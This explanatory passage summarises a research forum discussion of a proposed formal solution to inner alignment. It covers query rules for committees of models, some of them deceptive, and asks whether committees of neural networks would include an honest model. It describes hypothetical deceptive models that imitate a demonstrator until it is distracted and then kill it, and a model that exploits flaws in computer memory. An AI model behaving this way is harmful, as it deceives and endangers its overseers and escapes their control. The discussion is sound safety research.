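Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer queries if deceptive models are a small minority. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models and at most ten are deceptive. The system follows the majority if the majority leads by more than ten models or is unanimous, and otherwise queries the supervisor. Removing the deceptive models could never reverse a lead that large. The first few queries each remove nearly half of the models, and a query might remove just one only when about ten are left. The rule needs at most 19 queries, compared with 999 for the consensus rule.

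However, the other models can be wrong too, and the system may make a mistake by following them. Kosoy assumed that such mistakes are safe, and wanted a formal justification for this. She also assumed that querying is never more dangerous than acting, an assumption she thought people should question. Christiano agreed that her rule settled how many queries are needed when the demonstrator always gives the same answer to the same question. But the number grows with the ratio of the deceptive models' total weight to the correct model's weight. That ratio is ten in the example, and he thought it could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more in reality. He also worried that all the trustworthy systems might stop and wait at the same time.

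Koen Holtman described how the method can fail if α is too high. In his example, there are ten billion equally weighted models, and all but one are deceptive. The deceptive models copy the demonstrator perfectly until a moment when the demonstrator is distracted, then all choose the action that kills the demonstrator. With α at 1/10,000, the learner keeps only 10,000 models, and the correct one has a one in a million chance of being among them. With α below one in ten billion, the learner keeps all the models and queries in time. Holtman accepted that the method then works, provided that the correct model is in the set. The theorem likewise gives no guarantee when α is above w.

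### Committees of neural networks

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", objected that the paper assumed away the problem of deceptive models. Rohin Shah answered that Bayesian updating also selects models and could select a deceptive one, and that the algorithm prevents this with some probability. Hubinger withdrew the objection but kept a practical one, that ordinary neural network training finds a model that is easy to reach instead of weighing every possible model. If the model it finds is deceptive, the existence of a correct one doesn't help.

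abramdemski suggested instead forming the committee from networks produced by 100 training runs with different starting points and settings. But Hubinger pointed to evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, which makes it more likely that they are all deceptive. Kosoy suggested adding randomness to training, or training a second network to support the opposite prediction and comparing how easily each one learns. Neither suggestion comes with a proof that the committee will include an honest model.

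Vlad Mikulik, another commenter, said he would feel safer with such a group than with a single model, but thought it might reduce the problem without solving it. Cohen agreed that networks may share errors, and said he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

The guarantee also covers only the models' outputs. Kosoy noted in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that a model could do damage through the physical side effects of running it. abramdemski gave the example of a model that learns to exploit flaws in the computer's memory. The consensus rule runs every surviving model on each request, so a larger committee is more likely to include such a model. The best defence Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it.

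Some researchers think that systems trained to imitate people are unlikely to be dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examined and rejected six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 argument from deceptive alignment and a 2016 argument of Christiano's. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a forum post, also defends imitation, but on the condition that the system's goal-directed behaviour comes from the person it copies and doesn't arise separately inside the model. The post acknowledges that meeting this condition will take hard engineering, theory and some philosophy.
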